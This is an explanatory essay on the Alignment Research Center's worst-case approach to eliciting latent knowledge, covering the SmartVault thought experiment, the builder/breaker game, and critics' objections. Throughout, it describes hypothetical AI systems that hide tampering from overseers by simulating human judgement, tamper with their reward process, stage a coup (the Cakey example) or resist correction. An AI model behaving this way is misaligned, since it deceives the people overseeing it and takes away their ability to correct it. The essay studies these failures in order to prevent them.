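# Choosing a possibly unsolvable problem: ARC's worst-case approach to eliciting latent knowledge

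## The problem ARC set itself and the game it used to attack it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including facts that people cannot check. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and would accept a training method as a solution only if it worked however the system happened to think. They did not know whether any method could do this, and Christiano put the chance at about even. They credited researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organisation, with an interest in the problem long before their own.

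The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) had introduced it that April. ARC's job notice *ARC is hiring*, which followed the report, lists Paul Christiano and Mark Xu as the whole research staff. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, collaborated with them on the writing. ARC ran almost no experiments, because its researchers could nearly always use pen and paper to find a flaw in a proposed method.

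### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The vault has a great many sensors and actuators, which are devices it can use against a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robbery, so an AI operates them instead.

A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage scores well. Nobody has to understand the actions themselves, which is the system's great advantage because the best plans may be too complicated for a person to follow.

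This is also dangerous, because the search judges plans only by the camera footage. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it, can produce footage that looks as good as that of a plan that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would help for a while, but ARC did not want to depend on them. A capable enough system might find plans that fool them all, and an owner who must keep adding sensors is in an arms race with the vault's own security system. Sending in a guard has the same problem, because in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report.

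If the predictor correctly forecasts that a tampered camera will show a diamond, it must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its computation, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering. ARC's idea was to give the predictor a second output, the reporter, which uses the same internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. The owner could then ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and reject any plan for which the answer is no, without learning how the theft would have worked.

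### Why correct answers in training do not make an honest reporter

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions whose answers people know. A weak AI would run the vault, so that people could tell from the footage everything that happened, including any clumsy attempt at tampering. They would train the reporter on their answers and hope that it stayed honest when a stronger AI made plans that nobody could follow.

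To see how this might fail, ARC supposed that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend directly only on the variables with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying these conditional probabilities together gives the probability of any complete state of the world. The predictor fixes the variables it is given, which are the early footage and the actions, and infers probabilities for all the others, including the later footage. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, those probabilities must reflect the tampering.

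People in this test case also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one from the predictor's. A person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

Two different reporters would now do well in training. The direct translator, which ARC wants, answers from what the predictor has inferred about the room. It converts the predictor's variables into human ones by going through the points in space, finding the diamond and saying where it is. The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

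Since people can tell what happened in every training example, both reporters give the same answers in training and have the same error. Gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its error, could therefore produce either one. If some examples are labelled wrongly, the simulator scores better than the translator because it reproduces the mistakes. Once a stronger AI finds a plan that fools people, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator says that nothing is wrong.

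Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the training environment as a graph of causes and effects that includes the system's answers and the evaluator's feedback. They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes are regular enough to learn, then under some technical conditions every sufficiently capable system ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator, provided the training method does not favor any one system among those that perform equally well. One of their examples is a system trained to say whether code is correct. Even if an engineer labels all the training code correctly, the system may have learned to predict the engineer's labels rather than correctness,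 and the difference appears only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

With this proviso, the theorem does not rule out ARC's project, because it does not apply to a method that inspects the system's internal computation and favours one kind of reporter. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, which ARC was not willing to assume.

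### The rules of the game

ARC looked for something better than this baseline by playing a game with two roles. The builder proposes training methods, and the breaker describes cases in which they fail. A round goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, such as a predictor and a person who reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the method should produce in that case.
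4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the method could produce instead.
5. The builder may contest the case, by asking for more detail and finding a contradiction in it, or by arguing that the method would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder's defence holds, the breaker has to find another test case. If it does not, the builder has to find another method.

ARC calls the standard behind these rules "worst case". A method fails if there is any plausible way the trained system could work that would make it give clearly false answers. A case is plausible if it is coherent and consistent with what we know of the world, even if it is very unlikely. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the method from outside ARC, allows any counterexample, however improbable. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which continues the game with other people's suggestions,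 requires the builder to show that a failure is impossible. ARC did ignore silly cases, such as a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana", because it thought ordinary training techniques would weed them out.

This is why a Bayes net can rule out a method even though no real neural network is one. Christiano and colleagues concede that a trained model will be a mess of heuristics, special-purpose models and algorithms nobody has thought of. But reasoning by Bayes net is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, and a real system might well do something similar part of the time. They also see no reason why honesty should be harder for a system that reasons this way, so they think a method that fails for a Bayes net would probably fail for a messier model too. One can also work through a simple case in an afternoon instead of waiting for an experiment.

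The breaker has obligations too. A counterexample must describe a system that gives a bad answer while knowing better, which means showing three things:

- **The system understands the question.** It is enough that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms involved.
- **Its answer is unambiguously wrong.** A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original meets this test. Someone who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years does not, since people could argue about whether it is still the same diamond.
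- **It knows that the answer is wrong.** The best evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

ARC had no formal definition of knowledge and did not think it needed one yet, because the existing methods failed even in cases where nobody would dispute what the system knew.

The builder's method must also be competitive. Training a system with it must take only a little more computation than training the same system without it, and the resulting system must run about as fast and do its original job about as well. If honest systems were much more expensive or much weaker, someone would have a strong incentive to build systems without the safety method.

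### One run of the game

The baseline method failed against the human simulator because its labels recorded only the judgements of people watching the footage. The builder next takes labels from someone who knows more. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then says what really happened.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong and is penalized in training.

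The breaker replies with a better simulator, one that reasons like a tireless person who checks for all hundred. Doing this perfectly would take an impossible amount of computation, so the breaker settles for a reporter that does it as well as it can. This reporter misses the operator's trick only when the predictor misses it too. In those cases the direct translator is also wrong, so training gives the translator no advantage. Later the AI attacks by using a fact about transistors that no human knows. The translator reports the tampering, but the simulator doesn't, because it checks only for what a person could think of.

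If the problem is human ignorance, the builder can try to reduce it by using AI assistants to help people do science much faster, until the operator understands whatever the predictor understands. Several proposals aim to train such assistants safely, including debate and iterated amplification, which break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work perfectly.

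The outcome of this round depends on the requirement that the method be competitive. Gradient descent and science are different ways of acquiring knowledge, and gradient descent may be far more efficient for some kinds of knowledge. ARC's example is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more compute to train. If the method has to stay competitive, then, assisted science may not discover everything the predictor has learned, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed person the method can produce will pass every test in training. A builder could still win this round by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, about as efficiently, but ARC did not see how to show this.

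So the builder tries to give people the benefit of gradient descent directly. In a speculative scheme called imitative generalization, a computer searches for the change to people's model of the world that lets them best predict the footage, with a penalty for changes they find improbable. If it works, people end up with the best model the compute budget allows, which an operator can use to plan and to label data.

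The breaker responds that the best model may not contain the concepts people use, a problem called ontology mismatch. The model might describe atoms and have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". ARC worried more about models whose parts match no human abstraction at any level, not even atoms. People who adopted such a model could predict every pixel of the footage and still not know how to label anything except the footage.

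ARC did not think this settled the question. It imagines aliens who are simulating our universe giving us the program. Working out the universe's rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might find within a few years which parts of it correspond to people and tables, and the right correspondence might be obvious once found. However, a builder has to say how people would recognise it, for any model they might receive. This is the original problem again, in which someone has a model that predicts well and wonders what it implies about the diamond.

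In each of these rounds, a better-informed version of the human simulator remained a counterexample. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* treats the simulator as an instance of a much wider class of counterexample, in which feedback that fits the behaviour people want to teach also fits a precise model of the process that produces the feedback.

Since better labels did not separate the two reporters, ARC turned to penalties, extra terms in the training objective that favour one reporter when both answer equally well. A penalty on complexity ought to favour the translator, which needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the definitions can grow longer as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor the simulator is simpler. A penalty on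 computation time seemed more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. However, in a net of ten trillion variables even looking things up takes a lot of computation, and simulating a person may take less unless the training questions require very hard inference. ARC could not show how to construct such questions. ARC also considered penalising inconsistency, such as when a reporter mentions tampering in one situation and denies it in a nearly identical one where people could not have seen it. But a bad reporter could learn to look consistent on any checks people can apply, and for a large predictor that too might take less work than translating. ARC thought this last argument was far from conclusive, and left the penalties on time and inconsistency open for further research.

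ARC hoped that enough rounds of the game would produce a method that held up in theory and was ready for experiments. Failing that, it hoped to find a test case that no proposed method could handle, one clear enough to cast doubt on the belief that an honest reporter must be possible.

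## Why ARC thought the attempt worthwhile even if no solution exists

Christiano and colleagues disagreed about how likely they were to succeed, and their report gives only Christiano's estimates. He gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture of the problem. Earlier in 2021, in *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), he had set a broader goal of finding training methods for which nobody could tell a plausible story ending in "egregious misalignment", his term for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He wrote that this "may just be an impossible task", put the chance of finding such a method at 25–50%, and named feasibility as one of his biggest concerns.

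A solution might exist without anyone finding it, or someone might find it too late. The 50% is the chance that a solution exists, and the 25–50% is the chance that someone finds one. The test for a solution is fairly lenient, because a method passes if nobody can think of a way it would fail. Christiano also gives a 50% chance that the wider problem is soluble at all, so he seems to have thought that if a solution existed, someone was at least as likely as not to find it. None of these figures is the chance that a method will be ready in time. The 25% comes nearest, but it is the chance of progress, not of a solution. The ELK report also expresses optimism about significant progress by the end of 2022, though a clear sense of why the problem is hard would have counted as such progress.

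Christiano says the 50% comes from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and that it would be crazy to be confident in it. The project had looked much harder to him ten years earlier, and he had since found ideas that dealt with several of the obstacles. Modern machine learning also relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at scale, and he thought alignment might be solved by algorithms of the same kind. He also felt that good design should be able to exclude a system that turns on its makers, whatever neural networks turn out to be like. He compares this to stopping a malicious zip file from making a computer record its owner's keystrokes. Programmers have to take precautions against such attacks, but they should be able to prevent them without knowing any deep facts about compression. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,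 criticized this last intuition.

Such odds justify the work only if success would be very valuable. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the value of success with Cakey, an AI that learns by baking cakes that people score out of ten. Once it is clever enough, Cakey stages a coup and forces everyone to give its cakes tens forever. ARC's rough plan for avoiding this was to search for a model of the world as useful as Cakey's without training a system that pursues high scores. An ELK method would then translate the model into facts people care about, such as whether the people in a predicted future are alive. People with AI assistance would use those facts to score futures, and developers would train the real system on the scores. Every step had open problems, but ARC believed much of the difficulty lay in the translation.

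The argument for trying despite the odds has four premises:

1. Methods that work on today's systems may fail abruptly on stronger ones.
2. The worst case may be easier to work on than the realistic case.
3. Theory problems often end either in a solution or in a clear reason why there is none.
4. Even a failed attempt leaves useful by-products.

### Failure without warning

Christiano and colleagues thought that an alignment method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might work on an AI of roughly human ability, but could break down quickly once systems become superhuman in important areas. There might be no clear warning until the danger was close, and if AI was advancing fast, there would be little time to invent a replacement. ARC therefore wanted methods that would keep working however far developers scaled up their models.

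ARC had no measurements to support this premise. If the failures appear only in systems that can outwit people, nobody could have observed them in the systems of 2021. The premise is therefore a reason for caution, and how strong a reason depends on how much one trusts the alternatives. Christiano and colleagues found that people who were optimistic about alignment hoped either that honest reporting would turn out to be easy even for very capable systems, or that weaker systems, which people could still supervise, would help solve alignment before stronger ones caused trouble. Nobody they spoke to was content to leave the problem unsolved and live in a world where people could not tell whether a factory their AIs were building in Tanzania would make drones to kill them. Either hope might be right, but ARC did not want to depend on it.

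This argument supports looking for methods that would keep working after a large jump in capability. It does not fully justify ARC's standard, because ARC would reject a method that worked after every jump that is at all likely but failed in some coherent, far-fetched case. ARC goes further because the stricter standard might be easier to work with.

### Why the harder problem might be easier to work on

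Predicting how a training method will behave in practice requires knowing what neural networks tend to learn and how this changes as they grow. Rejecting a method under ARC's standard takes only one story about how it fails, and the story can be about a toy system. Christiano and colleagues therefore thought they could test many methods on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. They added that an ambitious goal narrows the search, if it can be reached at all. The models of 2021 were also too weak for experiments to show many of the failures ARC worried about. By the time such experiments became straightforward, there might not be long left to act on the results.

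*My research methodology* gives an example of how quickly this can go. Christiano wanted to know whether imitative generalization, a scheme that searches for a better model of the world for people to adopt, could fail. He imagined an extreme ontology mismatch, in which an AI predicts everything by simulating atoms. The story turned out to be inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. But he could fix it by supposing that the AI uses shortcuts, as it must, and that these are alien to people. He then went back to improving the scheme without running any experiments.

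A commenter on the essay objected that this makes only half of the job easier. Researchers can reject a method by finding one plausible story in which it fails, but to accept a method they have to know that no such story exists, which seems to require understanding how the system behaves. The commenter also worried that a solution might work on toy cases but not on real ones. Christiano replied that every existing method still failed on toy cases, so researchers could keep iterating quickly for a long time. He agreed that it was an open question how close they would be to a working solution once a method had passed all the toy cases. The premise therefore holds for rejecting bad ideas, which was most of what ARC was doing in 2021, but much less clearly for confirming a good one.

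Many machine-learning researchers had told ARC that they distrusted theoretical work on alignment because it lacks good feedback. Christiano and colleagues largely agreed, but thought that precise counterexamples gave them the feedback other theorists lacked. As evidence, they reported that their view of the problem had changed. At first they thought the core difficulty was finding any training objective that prefers the direct translator to the human simulator. By the end of 2021, several of their penalties seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem, and they no longer knew whether there was a fundamental difficulty or only a long list of technical ones. This is some evidence of progress, but ARC was judging its own work, and none of its methods had yet withstood the search for counterexamples.

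### How theory problems end

Christiano regarded the real alignment problem as messy and practical, and the worst-case version as more like a problem in theory. He thought that in mathematics and theoretical computer science it is surprisingly often possible either to solve a problem or to develop a clear picture of why one can't. Working on the worst case could therefore be useful in two ways. It might produce an algorithm for which nobody could find a failure story. Or, if every algorithm failed, he might combine the failure stories into one account of why alignment could be impossible, which he called "a really great consolation prize".

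A comment on *My research methodology* compares the essay's method to that of Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist who studies what networks of computers can and cannot do together. Lynch and her colleagues would look for an algorithm until they got stuck, then try to prove that none exists until they got stuck on that, and then go back to looking for one. ARC's builder and breaker alternate in much the same way. Alternating helps because the reason one algorithm fails may turn out to apply to all of them, and the gap in an attempted impossibility proof may suggest an algorithm. Lynch advised against working on impossibility alone, since the task may be possible after all.

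However, some theory problems stay open for a very long time. Christiano allowed that worst-case alignment might be as hard as P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. He thought alignment would be worth working on even then, because theorists have at least learned a good deal about why P versus NP is so hard to settle. It was still open in December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that there were no good approaches to it. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that theorists had treated as a warm-up since the late 1970s. That problem turned out to be solvable, but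 solving it took more than four decades, and ARC was worried about running out of time.

Christiano remarks that academics typically choose problems because they look tractable. If so, the high rate at which theory problems get settled partly reflects how theorists choose them, and it is weaker evidence about a problem that ARC chose because the stakes were high.

Christiano's main concession is that his problem statement is "incredibly imprecise", both about what makes a story plausible and about what a method may assume about reality. A theorist's worst case might be a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, which anyone can describe fully by listing its points and the lines between them, but his is a story about the world, where too much is going on for anyone to specify it completely. In his defence, he says that theorists also begin with a vague hard case, such as a graph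 made of two dense clusters with two lines between them, and seldom need to write out the rest. The parts of his stories that matter can often be made exact too, for example by specifying the order in which a system searches for proofs.

To test how much the imprecision matters, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, offered Christiano a story that seems to defeat every method. The designers overlook some circumstance, the system learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they considered, and then the overlooked one arises. Christiano answered that he would push for details, such as what the rule is and why it leads the system to kill people, until the story either stopped making sense or seemed plausible enough. Shah liked the general approach but did not think he could apply it himself, because he could not reproduce Christiano's intuitive judgement of when a story is plausible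 enough.

The lack of an exact definition hinders the search for a method less than it hinders ARC's fallback of showing that none exists. A builder can propose an algorithm without defining the problem exactly, but a proof that no algorithm exists has to state exactly what would count as a solution. Without that statement, ARC could at best describe a case that defeats every idea so far, and someone might later find an idea that works. Friedl and colleagues had to specify an exact model before they could prove their impossibility theorems.

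### What cryptography's record suggests

Christiano points to cryptography as a field that started out just as vaguely. Its early researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned these into definitions. One such definition, semantic security, roughly requires that an encrypted message give an eavesdropper with limited computing power no useful information about its contents. Researchers working on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, likewise began with loose ideas of "cheating" and "learning". Christiano admits that most of theoretical computer science gets past this vague stage quickly. But very few people had tried his approach to alignment, so it was hard to say that alignment had been stuck at that stage for unusually long.

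Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a background in cryptography, wrote in the comments on *My research methodology* that the analogy had made him a lot more pessimistic, and asked why it had not done the same to Christiano. He also asked what would happen if researchers could never be very confident that their definitions, assumptions and proofs were correct.

Cryptographers had been arguing about this for years. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2004) examined several typical security proofs and found intuitive reasons to reject some of the conclusions. They argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics has limited relevance to the security of cryptographic systems and often produces misleading papers. Goldreich (2006) felt ridiculous answering such a claim, but in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* he accused them of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding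 a quarter of a century of research. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, also by Koblitz and Menezes, reviews fifteen years of their critiques. Its section on inadequate definitions covers side channels, in which a device leaks secrets through, for example, its timing or power use. A proof about the mathematics of a cipher can be correct and still not cover such an attack.

Christiano was not sure how to answer Dai. He said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases in which experts' analyses had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, though, theorists could easily describe possible attacks on practical systems, and the attacks went unaddressed because people do not care much about security. He took SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test case and guessed that its security proof had a material weakness that experts already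 knew about, since nobody expected the proof to cover every attack. He also doubted that cryptography and alignment were alike, because cryptographers defend against an existing adversary, while alignment researchers try to avoid creating one.

If his guess about SSH is typical, security proofs fall short mostly because people do not try to make them cover everything, and a breaker who does try might do better. But a partial proof is useful in cryptography because engineers can often repair a system after an attack, whereas ARC wanted its method for failures that people might have no chance to repair. The history of cryptography is good evidence that vague stories can become exact definitions, but much weaker evidence that those definitions will cover everything that goes wrong in practice, which is what ARC needed.

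### What a failed attempt would leave behind

Most of the by-products that Christiano and colleagues list would help fulfill one of the optimists' two hopes. If researchers hope that honest reporting will turn out to be easy, they need to know where the best methods could break down so they know what to measure. If the measurements came out badly, having training methods already worked out would let them adapt quickly. ARC thought that even in 2021, a best guess at a practical method would use many of the report's ideas.

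Researchers who plan to rely on weaker systems under supervision need to know how far they can trust techniques such as debate. The ideas behind ARC's failed methods might also help those techniques work on somewhat stronger systems. If AI systems eventually do alignment research themselves, people who have already worked on the problem will be better able to delegate it and oversee the results.

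ARC had already produced one of these by-products when it published, the argument that even perfect debate and amplification might leave a human simulator in place. That argument does not depend on whether ELK has a solution. The value of the other by-products depends more on how real systems behave. If real systems never fail in the ways the breaker imagines, the stock of methods will go unused. There may also have been easier ways to get some of the same results, since a team that ran experiments on whether models' answers reflect their latent knowledge would also learn what to measure.

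Christiano hoped that a hard case nobody could solve would also help experimenters by revealing the extra assumptions about the world that any working approach to alignment would have to make. Researchers could then check whether those assumptions hold.

### Theory alongside experiments

ARC called a worst-case solution its plan A and wanted many more people to play the game, including researchers who mainly ran experiments, but Christiano and colleagues described theory as only one part of an "alignment portfolio". Christiano had done both kinds of work himself. In 2016 he largely put theory aside for some years to help get applied work going, and in 2021 he was returning to theory.

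Christiano argued for doing theoretical and empirical work in parallel. He saw a good chance, perhaps 50%, that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work mattered, so he thought the field should not wait for theory. Experiments might also reveal facts that made alignment easier, or problems nobody had thought of. Even if theory succeeded, he expected the applied work that followed to cost orders of magnitude more than the theory. He expected convincing arguments and some years in which people tried and failed to find a plausible failure story, rather than a proof of safety. Some of the most important questions would still need measurement. A researcher might show on paper that training an aligned system costs only a bounded amount more than training an unaligned one, but researchers would need experiments to find out whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times.

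## Objections to choosing problems this way, and the replies

### Discarding a method on one counterexample

A participant in ARC's early 2022 contest for ELK proposals later reviewed the exercise. The reviewer had learned a lot from watching builder and breaker at work, but found it strange to reject a proposal because of a single counterexample. Ranking proposals by how much they were likely to reduce the risk of misalignment seemed more natural, since the aim is to minimize the chance of catastrophe and a method that only probably works still reduces it. The reviewer asked how ELK looked in cases of medium difficulty, whether ARC ever thought that a method improved the odds of an honest reporter by, say, 2%, and what ARC would do if it came to believe that human-level AI was two years away while it still had no solution. ARC had not yet set itself a test for when to stop, though it later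 did.

ARC had answered a similar request when its report came out. A reader of an early draft asked how likely each penalty was to help, especially where the others failed. The reader suggested that a sufficiently alien predictor might find it easier to predict what a person would say than to translate into unwieldy human concepts, and that penalties on complexity or computation time would then make things worse. ARC replied that its pen-and-paper method was poorly suited to such questions, and that once it gave up on the worst case it would want messier reasoning based on experiments.

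ARC still expected the penalties to help in practice. The SmartVault's owner could train many reporters, each with a different penalty, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. If a reporter takes little compute to train compared with the predictor, adding another can improve the odds of having an honest one, even when nobody knows which one that will be.

Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, thinks people often confuse different reasons for assuming the worst. One reason is that something is optimizing against you. A misaligned AI will look for gaps in its developers' defences, so closing most of them achieves little. Gradient descent is different because it isn't optimizing for a treacherous model, so the risk depends on how common such models are among those it might find, not on whether any exist. On this view, an adversary can't justify ARC's rule, because ARC's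 breaker wins by describing a bad reporter that training could produce, even if only rarely.

A better justification is that a solution to the worst case also works in easier ones. Cryptographers assume for this reason that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does. Researchers who reason this way can admit that the case they assume is far-fetched. But in Shlegeris's account, they also say that nobody has yet convinced them the assumption makes their problem impossible, so this defence fails if someone does.

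A machine-learning researcher who had written a thesis on worst-case assumptions expected most such assumptions to make the problem impossible. A learner that assumes nothing about the world cannot guarantee good predictions, by the "no free lunch" theorem. Another commenter replied that a learner can still guarantee low regret, which means doing almost as well as the best of a given set of strategies. The commenter hoped that building a robot that doesn't deliberately murder its owner was a similarly sensible goal. ELK resembles low regret in one way, since the reporter only has to pass on what the predictor knows, however little that is.

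The reviewer's proposal requires estimating how much each method would lower the risk, and ARC doubted that anyone could do this well without experiments. If good estimates were available, ranking the methods would be the better policy, particularly with only two years left.

### Whether the game leads researchers astray

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, raised an objection in a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He wrote that the game encourages researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". He gave the hope for worst-case robustness as an example.

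He illustrated this with an agent that learns to seek diamonds. Developers train a network to predict and imitate a large body of data, then reward it for approaching a diamond but not other objects. The breaker usually objects that these rewards fit two goals equally well. The agent might come to value diamonds, or it might model the process that hands out the rewards and value high reward, in which case it may eventually tamper with the process.

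Turner conjectured that after the first stage the network would know about training processes in general but would have no detailed model of its own training process. The rewards then reinforce computations that are active when the network makes its decisions. If the early updates strengthen a diamond concept, the network soon behaves as the developers want and training has little left to correct, so a circuit that models the training process would never receive enough reinforcement to develop.

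Turner acknowledged that this argument might fail. He objected that players tend to conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work, and then design something very complicated. He would rather ask which training settings lead an agent to model the feedback process. Researchers could start now by taking a network trained through imitation, finding the concepts that drive its decisions, and watching how reinforcement changes them. If they had to commit to a scheme tomorrow, they would have to go by today's probabilities, but he thought it premature to drop the simple approach while they can still learn more.

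Demski replied that the game leaves room for all this. A builder can answer a counterexample with an argument like Turner's, and if the argument rests on something testable, the builder can test it next. The builder can also claim only that a method will probably work, and the players then have to weigh each counterexample by its probability. Suppose a plan needs at least one coin to land heads. With ten coins, the chance that all land tails is 1 in 1,024, which may be unacceptable if the stakes are high enough. With billions of coins, the chance is too small to worry about. Demski compared the game to a search in which researchers can return to an unpromising branch when they get stuck elsewhere. He suggested that if players treat every counterexample as final, the problem may be how they play.

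Turner largely accepted this. He said he had not separated the ideal process from how he believed people usually practised it, and that he should be criticizing the practice. He added that he was relying on his imperfect memory of the practice and did not know much about how Demski played.

The concession helps ARC less than it helps Demski, because under ARC's rules a builder can't win by showing that a failure is unlikely. A careful player who follows those rules will still discard methods that experiments might have shown to work. That does less harm if other researchers are running those experiments, as Christiano wanted.

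Demski also admitted to a bias against empirical work, because he did not see how to generalize with confidence from today's systems to highly capable ones. He compared it to judging the landscape beyond a hill by looking only at the near side. For example, a large enough network might by chance contain two subnetworks from the start, one that models the training process and one that wants diamonds. Both would fit the training signal, which is the only thing that could favour one over the other.

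Turner expected the early updates to build simple features first, much as image networks learn to detect edges, and he expected these features to influence what the network learned later. He also pointed out that Demski's argument would count against any training objective, even a perfect one. Demski said he would regard the problem of deceptive systems as basically solved if someone had a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process, but he knew of none. The simplest program that fits a lot of data about our universe may well be a model of the universe, which would include the training process.

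Turner and ARC still disagree about whether highly capable systems will resemble present ones closely enough for experiments to settle such questions. Turner's approach is likely to produce answers sooner than ARC's if they do, but if they don't, an experiment could give false reassurance and be worse than running none.

### Whether ELK is the hard part

ARC called ELK an open problem that it believed was "central to alignment". In the discussion of the report, Cotra said that, as she understood it, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was quite skeptical that ELK could be solved in the worst case. MIRI's "visible thoughts" project instead encouraged developing AI whose thinking would resemble human thinking, so that problems like ELK would be easier in practice. That plan depends on developers continuing to build AI this way even if a more alien kind of system turns out to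 work better, and ARC wanted a method that would work for the alien kind too.

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2022 that ELK, like other plans, missed the hard part of alignment. He expected a "sharp left turn", when an AI's capabilities suddenly generalize far beyond its training. The new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as human technology accumulated through culture rather than genes. He illustrated the problem for a reporter by imagining observers who scan mammals' brains throughout evolution. They decode the visual cortex and plan to correct the animals' instincts once the animals are clever enough to understand genetic fitness, but the important changes arrive too fast and in a form the observers cannot read. He also thought that a reporter able to decode an alien mind might need dangerous capabilities of its own.

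Christiano answered that training updates the reporter along with the predictor, so the reporter is not a second AI trying to decipher the first. The problem is how to turn a reporter that is good before one step of gradient descent into one that is good after it. He had also considered other sources of new abilities, such as an AI searching internally for better hypotheses or designing new algorithms. He said some of these were real problems, but none looked like a reason to give up on the approach. An AI that was aligned so far would itself be trying to keep its new ways of thinking aligned. He asked for a description of what the AI would be computing when the reporter failed.

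One reader described how a model whose parameters no longer change could write notes to itself, test the ideas in them and use the results to write better notes. The reader compared it to an immortal scientist with a poor memory who is locked in an escape room and keeps encrypted notes on every trick that works. The whole system could become much more capable without further gradient descent, and a reporter whose parameters were also fixed could fall behind. The reader did not think this especially likely. Christiano had asked for this kind of story, but showing how one reporter might fall behind does not explain why no reporter could keep up.

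John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought Christiano was assuming that stating the problem faithfully and concretely was not the hard part. He argued that researchers who sense the same obstacle in plan after plan should try to make that intuition precise, and should mostly ignore plans that do not address the obstacle. He compared waiting for formal evidence to claiming that nobody has any idea whether an updated vaccine works until a large clinical trial is over.

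Christiano said that by "concrete" he meant being able to give examples, which need not be formal. He said he would probably agree with Soares if the idea had come from many failed plans, but that existing plans fail for more basic reasons, and nobody had a plan that overcame those problems and then failed at the sharp left turn. He imagined a cryptographer trying to stop attackers from getting between two people and intercepting their messages, while a skeptic complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard.

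Christiano and Soares disagree about whether an intuition about a shared obstacle is evidence before anyone can give an example of that obstacle. Christiano's position is stronger on one point, because a builder cannot tell whether a method avoids an obstacle that nobody has described. But his way of working can only deal with dangers that someone has described, and Soares was worried about dangers that nobody had.

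### Whether gross misalignment should be avoidable

In the comments on *My research methodology*, Yudkowsky attacked the intuition behind Christiano's optimism. Christiano had originally called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that developers should be able to avoid whatever the empirical facts. Yudkowsky found this description bizarre, since they both agreed that such misalignment was the default result of optimizing for almost anything, such as paperclips. He wrote that a newcomer would conclude that a developer had to add unusual code to cause it, when nobody could yet write code that prevented it.

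Christiano changed his wording but kept his view. He said the zip-file attack is also the default in some sense if nobody takes precautions. He thought this was one of the few failures so clearly different from what a designer wants that one can hope to exclude them even in the worst case, though that did not make it easy to avoid. He also said that even if optimizing for almost anything leads to disaster, it does not follow that ordinary attempts to build useful AI will. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about the overall risk mostly because he thought it much more likely that "winging it" would work until early AI systems had changed the situation completely.

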